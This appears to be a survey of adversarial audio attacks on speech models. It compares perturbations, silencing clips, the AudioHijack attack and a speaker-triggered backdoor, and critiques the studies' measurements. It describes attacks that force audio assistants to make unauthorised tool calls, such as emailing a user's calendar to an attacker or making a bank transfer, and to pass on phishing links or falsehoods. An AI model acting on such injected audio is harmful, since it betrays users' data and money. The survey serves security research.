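| Liu and colleagues, prompted | White-box, recording unknown | 5 words | 1–1.5 s, 0.02–0.03 | Transcript begins with the phrase | 92.1–100% |
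| Liu and colleagues, targeted | White-box, recording unknown | 5 words | 1.75–3 s, 0.05 | Exact match | 83.9–99.6% |

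## Results on instruction-following models

A successful attack on a transcription model replaces the transcript with the attacker's words. If an instruction-following model outputs the attacker's sentence, such as "Unlock the door", there are two possible explanations. The model may have processed the recording as if a user had spoken the sentence, in which case an assistant might act on it. Or the attacker may have forced the sentence into the model's own reply, where it has an effect only if a person believes it, software acts on it, or the model continues from it.

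### Noise in place of a user

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the recording contains only two or four seconds of noise and the text prompt is empty. With white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, they shaped the noise so that the model would output "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". They tested each target at both lengths and at two amplitude limits, 1% and 10% of full scale, and generated ten outputs for each of the 12 combinations. All 120 outputs matched the target exactly.

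The repeated outputs show that the attack works despite random sampling, but they don't show that a new search would succeed. All 12 searches succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate. The test also had no other voice in the recording and no question from the user, either of which would usually compete with the target.

The targets read like things a user would say, but the test measures whether they appear in the model's output. Outputting "Hey Qwen" does not wake an assistant. The model may have transcribed the noise as speech, which would matter for assistants that act on spoken commands, or the noise may only have influenced which tokens it chose. Giving the model a calendar tool and counting its calls to that tool would help distinguish these explanations.

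Sadasivan and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model to ignore background noise, but a version of the attack noise made for playback through a loudspeaker still produced "Hey Qwen" every time.

Their other attack has no target string. It adds noise to a user's speech to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value:

$$\max_{d}\ \|E(x+d)-E(x)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

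where $E$ is the encoder. They describe the effect as worse responses, but the only task they tested was transcription, on 2,000 four-second clips. At the larger amplitude limit, the optimised noise made the model unusually uncertain on 62.75% of the clips, compared with 17.15% for random noise. The word error rate, measured against the model's own transcript of the clean clip, was 0.55 with optimised noise and 0.21 with random noise.

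Noise probably doesn't cause most of that 0.21 error rate, because random noise with a tenth of the amplitude gave the same figure. In one example, the model output "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" for the clean clip and "Lectures." for the one with random noise. Unless the scoring removes the label, that counts as an error rate of 0.5, although the model got the word right both times. At the smaller limit, optimised noise gave an error rate of 0.28, so it did little more damage than random noise.

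### Silencing a model and changing its task

Ma and colleagues put a short clip before recordings of real speech. When the clip was meant to silence the model, its success could depend heavily on the decoding method. On 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings, a 3.2-second clip silenced Qwen2-Audio 100% of the time with greedy decoding and 99.9% with beam search. A clip of the same length silenced Granite-Speech, an IBM model for transcription and translation, 98.5% of the time with greedy decoding but only 46.0% with beam search. The default beam-search settings favour longer outputs, so beam search often chooses one over an empty output. A 6.4-second clip raised Granite-Speech's beam-search figure to 81.1%.

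Ma and colleagues made the attack clip for Qwen2-Audio using the prompt "Transcribe the speech" and then tested it with other prompts. The model output nothing for 99.7% of the LibriSpeech recordings when asked for a French translation, and for 97.0% when asked about the speaker's gender. Ma and colleagues write that the attack's success rate stays above 97% on the English test sets when the prompt changes, but it was only 85.2% on a set of TED talks with the gender question. The attack was less successful on German speech, silencing 74.0% of recordings with the original prompt and 58.7% with the translation prompt.

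Most of these clips had no amplitude limit. A limit of 0.5% of full scale lowered the success rate on Qwen2-Audio only slightly, to 97.2%. Ma and colleagues consider clips with such limits effectively undetectable to listeners, though they report no listening test.

In their second attack, the user asks for a French translation, but the clip makes the model transcribe the English speech instead. Like Raina and Gales's attack on Whisper, this attack has no fixed target string. Without the clip, a language detector gave French an average probability of 80.8% and English 17.5%. With the clip, English rose to 96.0%. The word error rate was 6.3%, compared with the model's normal 5.2% when a user asks for a transcript. A low rate here means the attack succeeded. The clip worked equally well when the user asked for Chinese.

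However, the clip seems to have changed the language more than the task. When the prompt asked the model to give the speaker's gender in French, the model was still right 91.5% of the time, about as often as without the attack, but it nearly always answered in English. A second clip, trained on human transcripts instead of the model's own, reduced accuracy to 55.6%, and the model often output a transcript instead of an answer. Success in overriding one request is therefore weak evidence about untested requests.

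### Silencing only some speakers

Ma and colleagues also trained clips to silence Qwen2-Audio for one group of speakers and leave it working for everyone else. The training target was the end-of-text token for recordings from the chosen group and the model's normal transcript for all others. The attacker plays the same clip in both cases, so the difference has to come from information about the voice or the language in the model's internal vectors.

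The table shows how often each clip silenced its target group, with and without an amplitude limit. The last column gives the word error rate (character error rate for Chinese) for the group the clip was not meant to affect, before the attack and during the attack without an amplitude limit.

| Group to silence | Group to leave alone | Silenced, no limit | Silenced, limit 0.02 | Error rate of the group to leave alone |
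|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 85.4% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 68.4% | 4.5% → 6.6% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 21.6% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 32.5% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 63.7% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

The group an attack is meant to leave alone serves as a control, and by that measure some clips are less selective than others. The clip meant to silence women also silenced 14.7% of the men's recordings. The language attacks roughly tripled the error rate on English speech when English was the language to leave alone. Ma and colleagues write that these attacks don't significantly affect the other language, which is fair for French and Chinese but not for English.

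They suggest that the attack works better between English and Chinese than between English and French because English differs more from Chinese. The figures for silencing French and Chinese fit this explanation, but the clips for silencing English worked equally well whether the language to be spared was French or Chinese.

The amplitude limit had hardly any effect on general silencing, but it cut the selective attack's success rate for English speech from 85.4% to about 20%. Apparently, a quiet clip can silence the model altogether more easily than it can silence it for only one language. The results with the limit are therefore a better guide to whether selective attacks are practical.

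### A perturbation computed from the encoder alone

Ziv and colleagues need less access than the other groups. They compute gradients through the audio encoder and make no use of the language model's parameters. First they synthesise speech of the target command and run it through the encoder. Then they search for a single perturbation that makes the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for the command:

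$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+d)_t,\;E(x_{\text{cmd}})_t\big)\Big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d\|_\infty\le 0.02$$

Here $x_{\text{cmd}}$ is the synthetic command, $L$ is the number of vectors the encoder produces, and the cosine equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

As the formula shows, the attack adds $d$ to the waveform and uses the encoder's vectors only in the loss, so Roh and colleagues are wrong to list it as an attack that has to modify the deployed model. Its name, Universal Targeted Latent-Space Attack, may have caused the confusion.

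The perturbation enters before the codec, so compression could destroy it, and Ziv and colleagues don't report testing whether it survives. Roh and colleagues reason that the attack trivially survives compression, but they mistakenly place the perturbation after the codec.

Each of the three targets had its own perturbation, which was tested on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections: telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents, audiobooks from LibriSpeech, and one-second clips of single keywords. Random noise scored zero in every test.

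| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

The wake phrase did worst even though it had the most lenient scoring rule, which accepted spellings such as "quinn". Ziv and colleagues suggest that one-second recordings leave too little room for the perturbation and cover too few speech sounds. Lack of room is probably not the main reason, because the longest target did best on those same recordings. The unusual name may explain the result better.

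An attack counts as a success if the "decoded transcription" matches the command, but Ziv and colleagues don't give the prompt. A high match rate makes sense if the prompt asked for a transcript. In a conversation, a model that processed the recording as "Unlock the door" would more likely reply that it can't unlock doors, which would count as a failure. The attack is therefore best understood as making the model treat almost any recording as a spoken command. In a transcript, the third target, "I will delete your data", is something the speaker appears to have said, so it isn't evidence of a threat from the assistant, although Ziv and colleagues describe it as behavioural hijacking.

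They argue that access to the encoder is realistic because many closed systems reuse open encoders. But their experiments cover only one open model, apparently with gradients from that model's own encoder. They do not test whether a perturbation made on the public Whisper encoder would work on a system whose developers have retrained the encoder. They show that a search through the encoder runs 3.7 times as fast as one through the whole model, but they give no success rate for the slower search, so it is unclear whether the faster one is less effective.

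### AudioHijack and its forerunner

A different line of work puts the attacker's words into the assistant's reply. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues pointed out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) that an attacker doesn't need a connection to the model if an unsuspecting user will pass on a doctored image or sound. They demonstrated this on LLaVA, which takes images, and PandaGPT, which also takes sound. According to Chen and colleagues, the sound made the model output the attacker's instruction, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. These attacks were proofs of concept, with audible changes and no limit on their size.

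Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale and presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Their attack, AudioHijack, aims to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to receive no audio, refusing a harmless request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona and misusing a tool.

A major obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. When a model generates a token, attention weights determine how much each earlier part of its input contributes. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks failed on new requests when attention shifted from the audio to the request, so they added a term to the loss:

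$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{pen}}+\beta\max(\kappa-W,\,0)$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target, averaged over a sample of requests. $L_{\text{pen}}$ grows as the recording differs more from a version with natural echo. $W$ is the average attention on the altered audio. The last term is zero once $W$ reaches the floor $\kappa$.

The tests of each part of the attack used Voxtral-Mini, a three-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Attacks trained on a single request produced the intended misbehaviour in 18% to 65% of attempts with new requests, depending on the type of misbehaviour. Training on many requests raised this to more than 77%. The attention term added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of the single-request attack but only 1 to 14 points to that of the many-request attack, so most of the improvement comes from the variety of requests.

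Chen and colleagues report average signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 dB or more for the altered recordings, measured against copies of the originals with echo already added. These ratios suggest that the rest of the change is very faint, but they leave out the echo, which a listener might notice in a recording that should have no echo. They ran no listening test, so the claim that the attack is imperceptible rests on calculated measures.

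### How a forced phrase leads to a tool call

An assistant with tools works in a loop. The system prompt lists the tools and the format for calling them. When the model generates a call in that format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues generating text. If the software checks only the format, it will run a call even when an attacker's recording caused the model to generate it.

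Chen and colleagues used two kinds of target. One is a complete tool call, with the tool's name and arguments, which the software can run as soon as the model outputs it. The other is a short phrase agreeing to do something, such as download a file from a given address, usually followed by the opening bracket of a call. The model writes the rest itself, because a matching call is a very likely continuation.

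An opening phrase can also start a chain of calls. In one test, the phrase commits the assistant to listing the user's calendar and emailing the events to the attacker's address. The attacker can't write the email call in advance because it must contain whatever the calendar returns, so the model has to carry out the second step on its own.

For tool calls, the behaviour-match rate is a product of three shares:

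$$B=P_i\times P_s\times P_e$$

$P_i$ is the share of attempts in which the model makes the call or calls, $P_s$ is the share of those attempts with valid syntax, and $P_e$ is the share of the valid ones that run with the right tool and arguments. The string-match rate is a target-substring success rate, the share of outputs that contain the exact target. The next table gives both in percent, with string match first, for the three models that can use tools.

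| Target | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, complete call | 99 / 99 | 92 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
| Web search, opening phrase | 99 / 100 | 89 / 91 | 96 / 91 |
| File download, complete call | 100 / 100 | 85 / 83 | 98 / 95 |
| File download, opening phrase | 98 / 86 | 78 / 78 | 90 / 89 |
| Calendar, then email, opening phrase | 95 / 95 | 85 / 83 | 89 / 59 |

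The two rates are within a few points of each other in most cells, but the gaps have more than one cause. With the opening phrase for a download, Ultravox-v5 attempted the call 99% of the time, and the 12-point gap comes from bad syntax and wrong arguments. With the calendar target, Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. If every completed chain followed the forced phrase, the model carried out the plan in about two thirds of the cases in which it output the phrase, a shortfall that the string-match rate of 89% does not show.

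The behaviour rate can also be the higher of the two, as it was for Phi-4-Multimodal with the opening phrase for a web search. This happened because the model sometimes made the correct search call after a slightly different phrase.

Complete calls mostly did better than opening phrases, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are over-optimised for structured output. A simpler explanation is that a complete call leaves the model nothing more to do, while an opening phrase still needs a correct continuation. To isolate the effect of the format, they would have to force the same amount of the call in both conditions.

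### String match and behaviour match on 13 models

For the five misbehaviours that don't involve tools, Chen and colleagues made audio for ten targets on each of 13 models and tested it with 100 new requests, for a total of 13,000 attempts. Three language models judged whether the behaviour was clear and predominant in the reply. Across the five misbehaviours, average string-match rates ranged from 89% to 95%, and average behaviour-match rates ranged from 84% to 94%.

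The abstract gives average success rates of 79% to 96% on 13 models. Those two figures match the tool tests, where the behaviour rate averages 79% for the calendar target and 96% for the complete search call. The tests covered only three models, so the abstract's range shouldn't be read as the range across all 13.

SpeechGPT was a clear exception, with string match between 23% and 57% and behaviour match between 15% and 42%, depending on the misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the model's vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the search few options. The other two models with discrete input have more than 16,300 and were much easier to attack. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so a better test would compare versions of one model with vocabularies of different sizes.

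VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni had slightly lower behaviour rates for falsehoods. They were more likely than the other models to output the attacker's false statement and then correct it. A target-substring rule counts this as a success, although a user who read the whole reply might not be misled.

The two scores differ more in long recordings. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to make the model claim that it received no audio. In a three-minute clip, the target string appeared in every output, but the judges found the behaviour in only 85% of them. In a ten-minute clip, the rates were 66% and 58%. Altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised the behaviour rate to 89%. These figures are more relevant to recorded meetings than the main results, which use 15-second carriers.

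Chen and colleagues report no success rates for unaltered carriers. This base rate must be close to zero for a phishing link or a promise to talk like a pirate, but it is less clear for refusals. Each carrier was paired with 100 requests, most of them presumably written for other recordings, and "I can't help with that" would be a natural reply to a question about music when the recording has none. The base rate for refusals is probably still low because the exact wording has to match, but it could be higher under a behaviour judge, which would accept any refusal.

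### Commercial voice agents and Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial models through their APIs, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. For each misbehaviour, they used 50 attempts that had already succeeded on the open models used to make the audio. The table gives the behaviour-match rates.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral-Mini from Mistral | Voxtral-Small from Mistral |
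|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to receive no audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The Azure success rates are higher because the tests used only attempts that had already worked on the open version of Phi-4-Multimodal. The tool attacks succeeded on the open version about 85% of the time on average, so including the failures there would lower the 58% on Azure to about 50%. With 50 attempts for each misbehaviour, a rate near the middle of the range is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

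The first two columns come from hosted versions of the models that Chen and colleagues used to make the audio, so they show that the attack still works when the tool format and other details of the service change. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because its language model is different from Voxtral-Mini's and much larger, though the two share an audio encoder. Every rate was lower on Voxtral-Small, and the rate for the phishing link fell most, probably because a link has to be exact to be of any use.

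Chen and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the study relied on "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that in practice developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

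Microsoft describes the study accurately. Chen and colleagues' "voice agents" were hosted models that they gave their own tool definitions, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine any integrated platforms or devices. Their results therefore don't show that a recording could make a finished Microsoft product send someone's calendar to a stranger.

The reply is less convincing as reassurance. Microsoft's hosted model made the unauthorised tool calls in more than half of the attempts, so the application has to provide the protection. The reply leaves this to each developer and doesn't name a measure that would stop this attack. The results for Voxtral-Mini suggest that asking the user before sending an email would probably help. But five of the six misbehaviours, such as including a false statement or a phishing link in the model's response, need no tool, so limits on tools would not prevent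 them.

Some press coverage overstated the threat. Futurism describes inaudible sounds that give criminals access to private photos and bank accounts, and CyberInsider writes that hidden commands can hijack voice assistants "without users hearing anything unusual". The study did not test finished assistants or whether users can hear the attacks.

The last table has the same columns as the one for transcription models. Limits without a unit are again on a scale with a maximum of 1. When the last column gives two ranges, the first is for string match.

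| Study | Access | Target length | Perturbation limit | Scoring rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, targeted | White-box, noise is the whole recording | 2 to 6 words | 2–4 s, 0.01 or 0.1 | Exact match | 100% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, untargeted | White-box, recording unknown | No target string | 4 s, 0.01 or 0.1 | More uncertain than on 99% of clean clips | 15.45–62.75% |
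| Ma and colleagues, silencing Qwen2-Audio | White-box, recording unknown | Empty | 3.2 s, from 0.005 to no limit | Empty output | 97.2–100% |
| Ma and colleagues, silencing Granite-Speech | White-box, recording unknown | Empty | 3.2 s, no limit | Empty output | 46.0–98.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, transcription instead of translation | White-box, recording unknown | No fixed string | 3.2 s, no limit | Average probability of English | 96.0–96.4% |
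| Ma and colleagues, selective silencing | White-box, recording unknown | Empty for one group | 3.2 s, 0.02 or no limit | Empty output in the target group | 18.1–92.6% |
| Ziv and colleagues | Encoder gradients only, recording unknown | 2 to 5 words | 0.02 | Normalised match, with aliases for "Hey Qwen" | 72.8–92.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, 13 models, no tools | White-box, recording known, request unknown | 4 to 10 words | Penalty for departing from natural echo | Target substring; behaviour match | 89–95%; 84–94% |
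| Chen and colleagues, three models with tools | White-box, recording known, request unknown | Opening phrase or complete call | As above | Target substring; behaviour match | 78–100%; 59–100% |
| Chen and colleagues, commercial models | White-box on a related open model, request unknown | As in the two rows above | As above | Behaviour match, after success on the open model | 14–98% |

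## Comparing the two kinds of model

If an attack puts the words "unlock the door" in a transcript, the transcript falsely records a spoken command. The software that receives it can't detect the error, so a smart-home system may open the lock. If an instruction-following model outputs the same words when a user asks about the weather, they are part of the assistant's answer. A lock that responds only to structured tool calls will stay shut, and the user will probably just be puzzled.

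An attacker who wants the door open therefore needs a different target string for each kind of model. The command itself is enough in a transcript, but an instruction-following model's reply has to contain a tool call in the right format, or a phrase that leads the model to make one. The model could also process the altered recording as a spoken command, open the lock and reply "The door is now open". A test that searches the reply for "unlock the door" would count that as a failure. If a comparison uses the same target string for both kinds of model, the attacker gains something different from producing it in each.

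The meaning of the string depends on how other software uses the output, because an instruction-following model can also transcribe speech on request. In *You Are the Trigger*, researchers trained Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to transcripts of one person's speech. They gave these transcripts to text agents as user messages in a simulated bank, then checked whether the agents made the transfer.

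| Measure | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript contains the request | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o makes the transfer | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet makes the transfer | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku makes the transfer | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus makes the transfer | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The transfer rates cover only transcripts that contained the request. With GPT-4o as the agent, multiplying the insertion rate by the transfer rate gives a transfer for about 53% of recordings with Whisper-medium and 73% with Qwen2.5-Omni. Whisper-medium led to fewer transfers even though it inserted the request more often. This order is uncertain because GPT-4o's transfer rate with Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across three training runs.

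The abstract's figures, 96.9% for insertion and "up to 87.5%" for execution, don't match these averages. The abstract's percentages equal 31 and 28 out of 32, and the researchers tested at most 32 transcripts per run, so both figures may come from a single run.

### Why 100% and 26% don't measure a gap

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time on DeepSpeech in 2018. In 2026, the waveform attack that Roh and colleagues compared with CodecAttack succeeded 26% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. Both attacks had white-box access and a separate perturbation for each recording, but the other conditions differ, so the gap in success rates does not show that instruction-following models are much harder to attack.

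| Condition | Carlini and Wagner | Roh and colleagues, waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSpeech, a CTC model | Qwen2-Audio, with a seven-billion-parameter language model |
| Task | Transcription, with no prompt | Answering a caller, with a bank's system prompt |
| Role in the study | The proposed attack | A baseline for another attack |
| Carriers | 100 Common Voice recordings | 50 speech carriers, possibly 25 clips used twice |
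| Targets | Ten incorrect phrases per recording | Bank-related sentences, PINs and tool calls |
| Attempts | Up to 1,000 | 50 |
| Loss | Sum over all spellings of the target | Cross-entropy on the target's tokens |
| Size of the perturbation | No fixed limit; peak 31 dB below the carrier's on average | Fixed limit; signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB |
| Search | Lowered the limit until no solution remained | Same number of steps as CodecAttack |
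| Compression | None | Opus at 128 kbps, included in training |
| Scoring | Exact match | Target substring after normalisation |

These differences could favour either attack overall. The older one faced neither compression nor a competing prompt, but the newer one used a much louder perturbation and a more lenient scoring rule.

CodecAttack reached 88% on the same model and scenario, so the waveform attack's 26% success rate reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of Qwen2-Audio. Comparing different studies would even reverse which kind of model appears safer. Lu and colleagues' clip made a CTC transcription model output "thank you" in at most 0.07% of attempts, while Ziv and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio output "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time. For the same reasons, that comparison doesn't show that transcription models are safer.

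### One backdoor on eight models

*You Are the Trigger* applies broadly the same method to both kinds of model, but it tests a backdoor instead of a perturbation. The attacker leaves the recordings unchanged and fine-tunes the model to output "I am hacked" in place of the transcript whenever a particular person speaks.

The training has two phases. The first makes the speaker's identity easier to find in the model's internal vectors. The second pairs the target speaker's recordings with "I am hacked" and other people's recordings with their normal transcripts. The target speaker's data consists of two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning model. All the tests use real recordings from sessions not used in training.

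The table gives the results for four target speakers. The last column shows how often the backdoor misfired on other people's speech.

| Model | Mean success | Range across speakers | Misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 25.9% | 6.0–66.1% | 0.0% |
| Whisper medium | 59.8% | 48.5–70.6% | 0.2% |
| Whisper large | 86.8% | 70.7–96.0% | 0.9% |
| Parakeet (CTC) | 61.9% | 38.1–80.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 32.0% | 8.3–50.9% | 2.9% |
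| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 20.5% | 3.8–43.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 18.0% | 5.2–48.3% | 1.3% |
| Voxtral-Mini 3B | 19.0% | 6.8–24.3% | 1.0% |

The average attack success rate was 59% for the transcription models and 22% for the instruction-following models. But Whisper small's rate, 25.9%, was lower than Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's, and the rates for the three Whisper models differed by more than the gap between the two averages. Larger Whisper models were easier to backdoor and larger Qwen models were harder, so that gap depends partly on which model sizes the researchers chose.

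The choice of speaker matters just as much. For a fifth speaker, the actor Judi Dench, success was 90.2% on Whisper medium and 92.4% on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, so the gap disappeared. The table gives means without intervals, but elsewhere the researchers report standard deviations of 7 to 25 points across three training runs per speaker on Whisper medium. For another speaker, Naomi Watts, the baseline rate on Whisper medium is 48.5%, 53.2% or 66.4% depending on the table.

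The prompts limit what the comparison can show. Whisper ran with its standard transcription settings, and the Qwen models had a system prompt telling them to transcribe the user's speech. The researchers don't give Voxtral's prompt. So the Qwen results only cover instruction-following models used for transcription, and don't show what would happen if a user asked a question.

The first training phase also differed. The transcription models continued to train on transcription while a temporary classifier learned to identify speakers from the encoder's output. The instruction-following models learned to output a speaker's ID as text, which may have prepared them less well for the second phase or disrupted their ability to transcribe.

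The researchers suggest that the Qwen backdoors were less selective because the text prompt dilutes the backdoor's effect and because the second phase partly overwrites what the models learned before. The second explanation fits the results better, since dilution alone would make a backdoor fire less often on all speakers. The Judi Dench backdoor misfired on 26.1% of recordings from FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection, with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and on 19.5% with the 7B version, but never with Whisper medium or Parakeet.

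The instruction-following model was more vulnerable in that its backdoor better survived further training, a difference that initial success rates don't show. When the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored models on ordinary parliamentary speech, the attack's average success for two speakers fell from 61% to about 1% on Whisper medium, but only from 46% to 32% on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

### The same perturbation on both kinds

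No published study appears to run one targeted perturbation attack on both kinds of model under matched conditions. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* comes closest, but its attack is untargeted. The attack alters a recording so that the outputs of several encoders, including Whisper's, move away from their normal values. The paper tests altered recordings on nine transcription models and four instruction-following models, at signal-to-noise ratios between 16 and 18 dB.

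When asked to transcribe, the instruction-following models had an average word error rate of 58.3% over 11 combinations of model and test set. The researchers write that these models are more sensitive than transcription models because they also have to align the audio with text reasoning. Their results support this only if the comparison leaves out HuBERT and Whisper, which the attack used to compute the perturbation. The other seven transcription models averaged about 48% over the three test sets, and including HuBERT and Whisper raises that average to about 65%.

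The encoder seems to matter more than the kind of model. On a set of English audiobook recordings, the attack raised the word error rate to 111% for Whisper and 97% for Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper. For the seven transcription models that the attack had no access to, the rate ranged from 20% to 64%.

The same four instruction-following models also answered 100 questions about audio. Under attack, the average quality score given by a judge model fell from 7.58 to 5.48. Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 6.63 to 4.58, or by about 31%. These drops are smaller than a transcript with nearly every word wrong might suggest. A model can often answer a question about a recording without getting each word right, but the two tests used different recordings and scales, which limits the comparison. The question-answering test had no random-noise control, so any added noise might have caused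 some of the drop.

*SoundBreak* (2026) tests the transfer of audio perturbations in the other direction, from a model that handles sound, images and text to Whisper large-v2. Its main measure on the original model is lost accuracy, which again doesn't show whether an attacker could choose the words.

The best available comparison for a targeted attack combines two studies of silencing, where the target string is empty. Raina et al. and Ma et al. both tested transcription of the same 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings, using similar attack clips. A 0.64-second clip silenced Whisper models up to medium size almost every time but never silenced Qwen2-Audio. A 1.6-second clip silenced Qwen2-Audio about 96% of the time, and a 3.2-second clip did so nearly 100% of the time.

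The gap in success rate is nearly 100 points at 0.64 seconds and would presumably be close to zero at 3.2 seconds. Comparing two models at a single clip length can therefore make them seem completely different or equally vulnerable, depending on the length. It would be better to compare the clip length at which attacks on each model reach, say, 95% success.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of their models, which are about nine times as large as Whisper medium. But Qwen2-Audio also has a different encoder (based on Whisper large-v3), a different decoder and further training. The earlier study didn't test Whisper large. Doing so would have helped separate the encoder's effect from the language model's.

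### The prompt and the language model

One explanation for a gap between the two kinds of model is that the attacker's words compete with the user's request. The best evidence for this is that AudioHijack had to be trained on many requests. With that training, its success stayed high even when Chen and colleagues varied the length and modality of the requests. Competition from the request therefore makes the attack harder to prepare but does not necessarily prevent it.

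The silencing results of Ma and colleagues suggest that competition doesn't always explain a prompt's effect. When a question about the speaker's gender replaced the transcription prompt, silencing of Chinese speech fell from 98.4% to 77.9%, as competition would predict. For German speech it rose from 74.0% to 83.3%, even though the attacker had not prepared for that question. An empty output is also an unusual target because it answers no request, so the test provides little evidence about whether "the library closes at noon" is easier to force after one question than after another.

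The probability that the language model assigns to the target text can also make an attack easier or harder. In transcription, the model favors text that matches the audio and reads like something a person would say. When the same language model has to answer a question, it favors text that reads like an answer. "Unlock the door" is therefore more plausible as a transcript than as a reply, while "I have unlocked the door" is more plausible as a reply.

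A tester can measure this before running any attack by computing $L_0$, the target's starting loss on the unaltered recording, summed over its tokens. If a five-token target has an average probability of 1% per token (as a geometric mean), $L_0$ is about 23. At 0.1% per token, it is about 35. The perturbation then has to reduce the loss by more in the second condition, which could account for a gap in results unrelated to the audio side of the model. $L_0$ is only a partial measure of difficulty, since a loss can start high and still fall quickly.

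These expectations sometimes help the attacker. In tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, a short opening phrase led the models to write the rest of a tool call. There is no equivalent result for transcription models because they have no tools to call.

### Target length and shared encoders

Target length affects both kinds of model, so differences in length can easily distort a comparison between studies. Length can't explain a gap when every model is tested with the same target, such as "I am hacked" in *You Are the Trigger*, though token counts may still differ slightly because models can split the same phrase differently.

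A shared encoder should make the two kinds of model more alike. Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack shows that controlling the encoder's output can be enough to control what Qwen2-Audio writes. If a transcription model had exactly the same encoder, the same perturbation would give its decoder the same misleading vectors, though the decoder might still produce different text from them.

How far the similarity extends probably depends on the model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech language models with pipelines built on a matching language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. An attack that makes Ultravox process a recording as the words "unlock the door" might therefore have much the same effect as those words in a transcript. This is only a prediction, because the tests did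 not cover behaviour under attack.

The same study found that pipelines did better than end-to-end models in background noise. If that holds, part of any gap between the two in an attack test could come from how each handles noisy speech in general. A random-noise control in every condition would show whether it does.

### Models that can't follow instructions

A model may also seem robust because it is bad at following instructions, including the attacker's. Two studies provide evidence for this, though both use spoken instructions rather than perturbations computed from gradients.

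*Piggybacking on Perception* tests 11 models with a malicious command played over the user's own speech. The researchers disguised the command in ten ways, for example by whispering it, speeding it up, translating it or using an ultrasound-based technique. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's response and tool calls matched the intended behaviour.

The average success rate of attacks ranged from 5.8% for the whispering disguise to 81.6% for the ultrasound technique. Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, averaging 26.95%, and most often against Gemini 3 Pro, averaging 69.10%. But without any attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of users' instructions correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers therefore warn that Flash-Lite's apparent resistance may partly reflect weak instruction-following.

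Across all 11 models, attacks also tend to succeed more often on models that follow ordinary instructions better. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite. Dividing each model's attack success by its score on ordinary instructions moves Flash-Lite from last place to seventh. This adjustment is crude, because obeying a clear request and picking out a disguised command are different tasks, but it shows how much the ranking depends on capability.

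However, more capable models aren't always more vulnerable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the highest score on ordinary instructions, 93.5%, but attacks on it succeeded 45.1% of the time, which was below average. The researchers suggest that better acoustic encoders make advanced models more sensitive to the attacks. Their tests can't separate this effect from that of better instruction-following, because the models differ in both.

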